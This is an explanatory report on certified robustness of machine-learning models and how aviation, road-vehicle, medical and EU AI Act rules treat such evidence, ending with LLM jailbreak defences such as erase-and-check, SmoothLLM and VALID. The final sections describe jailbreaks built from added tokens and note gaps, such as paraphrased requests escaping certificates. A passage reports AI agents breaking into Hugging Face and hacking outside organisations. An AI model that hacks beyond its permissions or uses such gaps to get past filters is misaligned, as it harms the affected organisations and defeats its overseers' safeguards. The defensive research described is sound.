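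Certified defences against poisoning prove that an answer would stay the same if an attacker had tampered with up to a stated number of training examples. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, the developer splits the data into, say, 100 parts, trains a network on each and takes a majority vote. Each inserted image ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 70 to 30, 19 inserted images cannot change the result. But each network learns from only a hundredth of the data, which reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against nine inserted images.

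In a confidentiality attack, someone might use the model's answers to copy it or to reconstruct its training data. Evidence of protection could include limits on who can query the model. Developers can also train with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can influence the model.

### After the sale

The company knows that new weights void the certificates, so it can plan to run the verifier again after retraining. Changes in the tunnel are harder to notice. If the operator replaces yellow lamps with white ones, the weights stay the same and all 1,620 certificates remain valid, but they apply to pictures the cameras no longer take.

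Certificates could also help with monitoring. The company could run the verifier on the 200 pictures it samples each month and record how many have a stable label. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the company would have a warning before anyone checked a label. The results of Sun, Mehra and colleagues suggest that fog could cause such a drop. People would still have to check some labels, because a stable label can be wrong. ISO's 2022 draft on formal methods also treats verification as continuing after the sale, with separate clauses on deployment and on operation and monitoring.

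### A credit-scoring model with 20 inputs

Most of the gaps are narrower for a small model with meaningful inputs. For example, if a bank's network has 64 units and 20 inputs, including income, debt and years in the current job, exact verification of one decision should normally take seconds at most. Murray ran a faster, inexact certifier on all 500,000 cases in a test set of tabular physics data, at milliseconds per case.

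People can also read the perturbation set. A loan officer can judge whether a decision should stay the same if an applicant has misstated income and debt by up to 5%. Suppose that, for one applicant, all the other inputs are fixed and the network's score works out as:

0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1, with both amounts in thousands of euros

The bank approves the loan if the score is above zero. With an income of 40 and a debt of 8, the score is 0.2. The true score is 0.028 lower for each 1% by which the applicant has overstated income and understated debt. The approval therefore holds for misstatements of up to about 7.1%, which is more than the 5% allowed in the perturbation set. The bank should set a separate limit for each input, because a single straight-line distance would mix euros with years.

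For a model of this size, the bank can often prove things about every possible applicant, for example that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. It can't prove that a 5% misstatement would never change a decision, because some possible applicants will always be just above or below the approval cutoff. Suppose 9,100 of 10,000 past decisions have a certificate. The bank could send future cases like the other 900 to an officer who asks for payslips, since a missing certificate identifies the applicants whose documents are most worth checking.

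The certificates still don't show that the borrowers will repay or that the model treats men and women fairly, and they don't cover an applicant who overstates income by 20%. The bank would need evidence that 5% is a realistic limit, which it could collect by, for instance, comparing stated incomes with tax records. No such evidence could justify a brightness limit for a dirty lens, because no number of brightness levels corresponds to one.

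### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. Even an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate.

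The linear classifier with the score 2a − b + 0.5 illustrates this. At the point (1, 1) it outputs "yes", and the output stays the same as long as each input moves by less than 0.5. An attacker who moves each input by 1.2 can reach (−0.2, 2.2), where the score is −2.1 and the output is "no". That output stays the same as long as each input moves by less than 0.7, so the altered input has a larger certificate than the original.

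Cullen and colleagues also point out that a guarantee for one kind of change may not cover another, and that backdoors and model theft need different defences. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to them. This matters less for a compliance file, which can report overall certified accuracy without revealing the radius for each input.

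They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. Administrative product certification offers some support for this worry. *SoK* (2026), which examines the Common Criteria scheme for security products, lists critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. An attacker defeated one certified PIN-entry device by attaching a paperclip to its internal wiring through a hole made in the casing. Still, the worry is mainly an argument against vague claims. A file that states the perturbation set next to every figure is much less likely to mislead.

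A better reply is that the input can be certified after the attacker has altered it. If the altered input is certified up to a limit r, the system gives the same label to every input within r of it. That includes the original if the attacker moved it by less than r, so the attack can't have changed the label. In the example above, the attacker succeeded only by moving each input by 1.2, well beyond the certified 0.7. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an attacker with a known limit. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone knows that limit. A bank that checks payslips may have a good idea of it, but a tunnel operator can't know how much a stranger with a sticker will alter the input.

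Certificates also help authorities check a provider's claims. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a single counterexample disproves a certified claim, whereas a claim of 60% accuracy under attack allows for individual failures. An authority that found one damaging change to a certified tunnel picture would have proof that something was wrong with the file.

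Newer research, such as *MRCert* (2026), aims to certify pictures after deployment even if an attacker has already added a patch to them. Other defences give a warning when a patch might have affected the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) notes that these warnings can be noisy and suggests taking several pictures in quick succession before deciding. A camera that takes five pictures a second could easily do this.

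### What could an assessor check, and who should set the threshold?

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* divides the evidence into yes-or-no items, such as whether test reports exist, and items that need judgement, such as whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios. Certificates mostly add to the yes-or-no items. For the tunnel file, an assessor could check whether:

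- the verified weights are the ones in the product, along with any smoothing or masking that the certificates assume;
- a proof checker or a second verifier confirms a random sample of the proofs, with an allowance for the chip's rounding;
- each disturbance in the risk analysis is in a perturbation set or has other evidence;
- the results list vehicles and empty lanes separately, with confidence intervals, counterexamples and time-outs;
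- the file gives the accuracy both before and after certified training;
- a dated record proves that the company set the threshold before the test.

An engineer who knows nothing about tunnels could do most of this. Deciding whether the list of disturbances is complete takes someone who does.

None of these checks would show whether 80% is the right threshold. The Act leaves that choice to the company, which knows the product best but benefits from a low figure. Paying an outside laboratory would not necessarily solve the problem. *SoK* cites security economists who blame weak evaluations on vendors choosing and paying the laboratory. A standards committee could hardly choose a sensible figure for every kind of tunnel.

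It would make more sense for the public authority responsible for the tunnel's safety to decide how many stopped vehicles the system may miss, because that decision is about how much danger drivers should face. Certified accuracy is only a means of meeting that limit, so the company could work out its own target from the limit, the number of wrong labels that the alarm rule tolerates, and how often real disturbances stay within two brightness levels. The target might be far above 80%, or the company might find that it should spend the money on cleaning the lenses instead. The AI Act does not give the authority this role, but a tunnel operator can already write a maximum miss rate into its purchase contract.

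## How do aviation, road vehicles and medical devices use such evidence?

Aviation authorities set safety limits for whole systems, as a road authority could do for the tunnel cameras. Under the EU's certification rules for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer must show that a failure which could destroy the aircraft will happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for "hazardous" failures and about once in 100,000 hours for "major" ones.

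For software, manufacturers assess how serious a failure would be instead of measuring such a rate. The more serious the failure, the more thoroughly they have to develop and check the code. For conventional aircraft software, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, lets them replace some tests with mathematical proofs.

Machine learning fits this approach badly, because engineers are supposed to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and they don't write requirements for individual weights. The EU's aviation regulator has therefore drawn up separate objectives for machine learning.

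### EASA's objectives for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out detailed objectives in a non-binding concept paper in March 2024. Under its approach, called learning assurance, the applicant has to justify how it collected the data, trained the model and tested the result, because checking the weights one by one is pointless.

The applicant first describes the operational domain. For a camera that finds the runway, this might be a range of distances, approach angles, light and weather. The domain determines which data the applicant must collect and which conditions it must test. For each objective, EASA gives "anticipated" means of compliance, meaning the evidence it expects to accept.

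| Objective | What the applicant verifies | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of training | Slightly different data or another random starting point gives a similar model | None given |
| Stability of the trained model | The output copes with ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational domain | None given |
| Robustness of the trained model | The model copes with edge cases such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial examples | "Promising", but limited to local evaluations |
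| Preservation of properties | Converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not harmed it | Specific methods, such as formal ones, "expected to be necessary" |
| Stability and robustness after conversion | The converted model copes with noise and adverse conditions too | None given |

EASA mentions formal methods under robustness, but most robustness certificates fit its stability objective better because they cover small input changes, such as sensor noise, rather than large ones, such as thick fog. They would not fully meet that objective either, because stability has to hold across the whole operational domain. An applicant with proofs for small changes to 1,000 test images would need other evidence for the rest of the domain.

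EASA also suggests using verification tools for training as well as for proof. The applicant can use an optimisation tool to search for damaging inputs, then add them to the training data and retrain. EASA warns that returning to training after a test may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent set. AESIA's guide also has providers repeat the cycle until the system passes, but it lacks this safeguard.

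The firmest wording on formal methods concerns converting a trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware. That hardware usually differs from the hardware used for training and often uses less precise arithmetic, and researchers have already used rounding to defeat certificates that were correct in theory. Graphics processors present even more difficulty. EASA notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover some of their features, including processing that is not fully predictable, and that they will need their own guidance.

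The objectives don't state how much noise a model must withstand or which verifier to use. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting the objectives.

### From concept paper to binding rules

The AI Act's requirements reach aircraft only through aviation law, so EASA has to write them into its own rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. On its consultation page, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications responding to the section of the Act that contains the robustness duty. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

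The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 of the four levels of AI that EASA (2026) distinguishes in an overview for Asian and Pacific authorities. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it decides or acts under a person's oversight. The proposal does not cover Level 3, in which a person may have little or no chance to intervene. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

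Comments on the rule proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA's terms of reference base the work on the 2024 concept paper, so the final rules will probably also leave formal methods as one option among several.

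The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an American one, is writing it under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and worked examples due in mid-2027.

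### A bearing that wears out

EASA has tried formal proof on a real application in ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), a study it published in April 2023 with the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace. According to EASA's summary, the application was a deep neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong estimate does not directly affect a pilot in flight.

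The network reads a recent history of sensor-based wear indicators and produces one number. The versions that Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released for testing verifiers take between 400 and 800 input values. Two of the properties are easy to state:

- Stability means that a small change in a measurement moves the estimate only a little.
- Monotonicity means that if an indicator climbs steadily over the period, showing more wear, the estimated life goes down.

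In slides on the study, Cofer (2023) describes robustness as a separate question of how the network responds near the edge of its operational domain.

The requirements apply to every possible history, but proving anything about all of them at once was impractical. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned each requirement into many local ones, each about a small region around one history in the test set. They first applied abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval bounds, and then used simulation to look for counterexamples.

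For example, suppose the estimate is 200 hours and sensor noise must not change it by more than 10 hours. If the calculated bounds are 194 and 207 hours, the property holds. If they are 185 and 213 hours, the property may still hold because the bounds may be too loose, so engineers run simulations. A run that gives 212 hours refutes the property, but even a thousand runs within the limits do not prove it.

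Kirov and colleagues report that the approach worked on this network, but they leave to future work how closely the local properties approximate the original requirement. Proofs around test histories do not together prove that requirement. According to EASA's summary, the tools also need further development before they can scale, especially for models with many inputs. The study recommends no particular tool.

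EASA passed the results to MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. According to EASA, the project's three examples were speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and inspection photographs. EASA said it is using the project's final report in the rulemaking.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The drone example, ACAS Xu, is also the best-known case of formal verification of neural networks. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

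Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and checked them with a new verifier, Reluplex. Some properties applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5.

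| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | Never advise "no turn" | Proved for all 42 networks |
| It is straight ahead, flying away but more slowly | Never advise "no turn" | Proved for all 42 networks |
| It is distant and much slower | The score for "no turn" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks |
| It is distant and much slower | "No turn" is never the worst-rated advice | Refuted for 35 of 36 networks |

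Unlike robustness certificates, the properties in the table cover a whole region of the operational domain and specify the correct behaviour. Engineers could write them because every input has a physical meaning. A pilot can agree that an aircraft should turn when another is straight ahead and approaching, but nobody can write a similar rule for the brightness of a single pixel in an image.

The small number of inputs matters too. If a verifier cuts each input's range into 20 slices, five inputs give 3.2 million boxes, which a computer can check one at a time. The bearing estimator has 400 inputs, so even two slices each would give more than 10¹²⁰ boxes.

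A collision-avoidance system can satisfy all ten properties and still be unsafe. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the difficulties, because the system keeps giving new advice as the aircraft move. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision.

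The standardised version of ACAS Xu uses tables rather than these networks. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed that the aircraft carry the networks together with part of the original table, and use the table wherever a proof about the networks had failed. This seems a sensible way to use an incomplete verifier, since a failed proof then takes up some memory but doesn't reduce safety.

### Road vehicles

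ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. Ansys, an engineering software company, says manufacturers have to use it together with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Neither older standard covers the kinds of errors that arise in machine learning or how good an AI component has to be.

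Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer builds an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why its evidence shows that the AI is safe enough. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) places design, verification and validation within a longer safety lifecycle. The evidence for robustness can include tests, simulation, analysis of the data and results from the road. It could also include a formal proof, but ISO/PAS 8800 requires no particular method and sets no failure rate. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer likewise chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

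Type approval is the procedure by which an authority approves a vehicle model for sale. The EU's 2022 type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's safety management, reviews the safety case and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads.

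Manufacturers could not confirm that limit by driving alone. By the rule of 3/n, they would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to be 95% confident, which would take a hundred vehicles running day and night about 34 years. They therefore rely heavily on simulation, and the regulation requires them to show that the simulation is credible.

A specific manoeuvre is much easier to test. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. As first adopted, it required the system to avoid a collision if the time to impact at the moment of the cut-in exceeds:

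relative speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Speed is in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. An authority can test on a track whether the vehicle brakes, without access to the network.

But passing a test shows little about how a vehicle handles fog or stickers, unless someone repeats the test with them. A separate UN regulation also requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks, but it prescribes no test for adversarial examples.

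More specific rules may follow. A working group under the UN's vehicle regulations lists lack of robustness, insufficient test coverage and limited detection of failures among the risks of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks regulatory documents. A May 2026 working document, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026), recommends that manufacturers define test criteria and thresholds for AI and keep evaluating it throughout the vehicle's life. The document is only a proposal, and it still seems to let manufacturers choose the threshold values.

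### Medical devices

Medical device makers have the most experience with the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art", which they interpret as accepted good practice. To show that a device meets this standard, a manufacturer searches the literature for other devices and treatments for the same condition, notes how well they perform, and sets acceptance criteria for its own device. It must keep this comparison up to date after the device goes on sale. A notified body usually reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices.

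Suppose that published systems for detecting diabetic eye disease find between 85% and 95% of cases. The manufacturer of a new system that finds 80% would need to justify the lower figure, perhaps by showing that the system works with a much cheaper camera. Such comparisons are possible only if other manufacturers have published the same metric. They report the share of cases found far more often than accuracy on blurred or altered images, so a manufacturer has little evidence with which to justify a robustness threshold in this way.

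The EU's medical device law requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and requires its developers to follow the state of the art in verification and information security. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published joint guidance on how this law and the AI Act apply together. Manufacturers can combine the documentation for both. The guidance doesn't specify a perturbation set or a pass mark for robustness, and it doesn't require formal proof.

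The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and reporting subgroup results with confidence intervals. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and "model evasion", which covers adversarial examples, among the threats to consider. The draft does not prescribe an attack to test against or a minimum accuracy under attack.

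The FDA does examine thresholds for particular devices. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, with targets set in advance of detecting 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing 82.5% of those without it. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported that the system detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%.

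The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. If the lower end had also needed to exceed 85%, the device would have failed. A rule about certified accuracy would likewise need to specify whether its threshold applies to the measured result alone or also to the lower end of the interval, because the tunnel company's 81% also passed its 80% threshold by less than the sampling error.

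IDx-DR also checks the quality of each photograph and prompts a retake if it is too poor. About 96% of the patients in the trial got a usable result. The quality check protects patients when photographs are blurred or badly lit, but it doesn't make the model itself more robust. It is similar to the fail-safe plans that Article 15(4) of the AI Act allows.

The FDA can also approve a plan for later changes to a model, including the tests for each new version and the acceptance criteria it must meet. A manufacturer with robustness certificates could include rerunning the verifier in such a plan, since retraining voids the old proofs.

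### Who sets the threshold and who checks it?

| Sector | Who sets the threshold | Who checks it | Status of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EU) | The authority limits failures of the aircraft; the applicant derives targets for the model | EASA, before approval | Permitted and considered promising for robustness; formal or similar methods expected for conversion |
| Road vehicles (EU and UN rules) | Regulations set limits for some manoeuvres and suggest a death rate; the manufacturer sets the rest | An approval authority, with a technical service | Permitted, never required |
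| Medical devices (EU) | The manufacturer, by comparison with other devices and treatments | Usually a notified body | Absent from the joint guidance, but a manufacturer may offer it |
| Medical devices (US) | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA can object | The FDA, for devices that need its authorisation | Absent from the draft guidance, but a manufacturer may offer it |

An outsider normally checks the evidence in every row, but not for most uses in Annex III of the AI Act. Aviation and road-vehicle regulators can also set thresholds more easily, because everyone counts crashes and deaths and wants to avoid them. A manufacturer can start from an accepted number of accidents and work backwards to its model's allowed error rate.

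Software that sorts CVs has no such starting point. No authority has decided how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, and usually neither the applicant nor the employer finds out about one. A provider could use the medical method of comparing its system with others on the market, but competitors would first have to publish how often rewording a CV changes their systems' results.

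## Can robustness be certified for general-purpose AI models?

A tunnel camera has one task, so its provider can list the disturbances that matter. The large language models behind chatbots write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, and their developers cannot foresee every use. The AI Act calls such models general-purpose and regulates them separately from high-risk systems.

The EU AI Act sets no robustness or cybersecurity duty for most general-purpose AI models, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The exception is models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed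 that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

### What Article 55 requires

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

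Article 55 refers to state-of-the-art tools more directly than any other part of the Act. Under Article 8(1), providers of high-risk systems only have to take the "generally acknowledged" state of the art into account. But the wording in Article 55 concerns how providers test, not how robust the model has to be. A provider could use the best tools available, find that its model is easy to manipulate, and still have met the testing duty. It would then have to deal with the result under its separate duty to mitigate systemic risks.

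Adversarial testing of a chatbot mostly means looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make it do what it should refuse to do. The Act's preamble lists circumvention of safety measures among the threats to guard against, so Nolte and colleagues classify resistance to jailbreaks as cybersecurity. They found no matching duty for accidental disturbances, so a model that gives worse answers when users make typos does not breach Article 55 for that reason alone. A high-risk system built on the model would still have to meet Article 15.

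There are also few "standardised protocols" yet. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. Until a standard exists, providers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that does not follow the code must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### What the Code of Practice counts as state of the art

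The Commission published the voluntary code in July 2025. Its safety rules are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks.

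This definition is nearly the opposite of the one in medical device law, where "state of the art" means accepted good practice. It matches the middle level in the Kalkar ruling. Once all providers adopt a technique, it becomes best practice and no longer counts as state of the art.

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, object that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art. They propose that a measure should be technically feasible now, have benefits that justify its burden, and be open to checking by outsiders. They want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to assess measures with help from independent experts. Robustness certificates would do very well on outside checking but, for the largest models, poorly on technical feasibility.

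The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, with several conditions on how providers carry them out:

- The results must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible.
- Testers must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model.
- They must test safeguards under attack, including attempts to jailbreak the model or to retrain it.
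- Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators.

For most systemic risks, the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days. Before the model goes on the market, the provider reports the results to the AI Office, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

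The Code comes closest to certificates when it lists techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour as one example of a possible safeguard, alongside filters and training the model to refuse. It does require safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the provider proposes and justifies the criteria for acceptable risk.

Following the Code gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools but says that only standards give this presumption. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

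### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and takes them to mean that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

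The first real test of the rules concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

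*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market launch. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. If the exclusion prevails, the state-of-the-art duty might not apply to a new model during the tests meant to show whether it is safe.

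### Why text is hard to certify

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, someone can add 20 tokens to a prompt in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. Verifiers avoid checking each one by analysing a continuous region of numbers but, as with the small sentence classifier, most points in that region match no text. Large language models, with many billions of parameters, are also far too large for verifiers, which already struggle with transformers of under 80,000 parameters.

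A more basic problem is how to measure the distance between two inputs. For images, researchers can assume that a tiny change leaves the right answer the same. In text, adding one "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. The number of altered words therefore cannot determine whether a model should ignore a change or respond to it.

A tool can easily check whether a classifier's answer has changed, because the classifier picks from a fixed list. A chatbot can refuse in thousands of different wordings, so the check has to be whether its answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Harm can depend on who is asking. The maximum dose of a painkiller, for example, is useful information for a nurse but may be dangerous for someone in a crisis. In practice another model, or a person, judges each answer or prompt, so any guarantee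 applies to the judge's verdict.

The input has no natural limit either, since a conversation can run for hours and include documents and web pages. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* that developers cannot even approximate the range of possible attacks. Analysing such large models is expensive and reveals little, companies that buy a model often cannot look inside it, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations of inputs and outputs the safeguards cover. A model with memory may also respond differently to the same prompt later in a conversation.

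Researchers have therefore certified narrower properties.

### Erasing parts of the prompt

In September 2023, Aounon Kumar and five colleagues published erase-and-check, which protects a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. It defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. To cover additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, the method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

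One of the shortened versions is always the original harmful prompt. If the filter recognises that prompt as harmful on its own, the tool will also block it whatever tokens are added. The guarantee requires no random sampling and no assumption about what the attacker knows, as long as the filter always gives the same text the same label.

The first version of the paper used the language model Llama 2 as the filter and reported certified detection of 93% of harmful prompts with up to 20 tokens added at the end. The tool let through 94% of safe prompts. The 93% is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter recognises, so the remaining 7% have no protection.

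The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the tool has to check:

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens anywhere | More than 5 × 10²⁰ |

Checking more versions of a prompt also makes the filter more likely to block a safe one. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, checking 21 versions would produce a false alarm about 2% of the time, and checking 1,811 versions would produce one about 84% of the time. The real rates would be lower because the versions overlap heavily.

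The certificate doesn't cover a paraphrased harmful request, because erasing tokens from the paraphrase never produces the original. The provider depends on the filter's ordinary accuracy to catch it.

### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and three colleagues introduced in October 2023, adapts the idea behind randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them, and returns one of the answers that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. The method works because some jailbreaks contain strings of characters that stop working after a few changes. Robey and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of one such attack to below 1% on several models. Using ten copies takes roughly ten times as much computation per answer.

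The guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. From this, the developer can calculate how likely one altered copy is to defeat the attack, and then how likely the majority is. If each copy has an 80% chance of defeating it, a majority vote among 11 copies succeeds about 98.8% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote succeeds about 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. A persuasive request in plain English is still readable with a few typing errors, so each altered copy may well defeat it less than half the time.

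*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) says the original assumption rarely holds in practice. It instead allows a small probability that the attack survives the changes, and the developer estimates this probability from known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more believable but weaker, because a new kind of attack may survive far more often than the known ones.

Deleting tokens at random instead of changing them allows a proof without such an assumption. Suppose the tool deletes each token with a probability of 97%. If an attacker inserts 20 tokens, all of them disappear in about 54% of copies (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.544), and those copies look exactly like copies of the original. If a classifier gives the right label to at least 92% of the original's copies, it gives that label to at least half of the altered prompt's copies (0.92 × 0.544 > 0.5), whichever 20 tokens the attacker inserted.

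But the classifier receives only 3% of the text. That can work for software files, because even a tiny fraction of a large file contains thousands of bytes. In 2023, Zhuoqun Huang and five colleagues certified 91% accuracy for a malware detector against edits of up to 128 bytes. A 100-word prompt, however, would shrink to about three words.

### Limiting the answer instead of the prompt

Cornelius Emde and colleagues (2025) found a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, by limiting what the model can output. Their method, VALID, suits a chatbot with a narrow subject, such as tax advice. A small second model, the guide, is trained only on texts about that subject and never sees the user's prompt. The main model writes an answer, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability of writing it is at most a fixed multiple of the guide's. Otherwise the system tries again,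 up to T times, and then refuses.

For an answer y of N tokens, the chance that the system gives it is then at most:

T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

G(y) is the guide's probability of writing y, and the developer sets k. The formula does not include the prompt, so rewording the prompt cannot raise the limit. Suppose k is 2, T is 1, and the guide has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ of writing a particular 50-token set of instructions for making a weapon. The system's probability of writing exactly those instructions is then at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is negligible.

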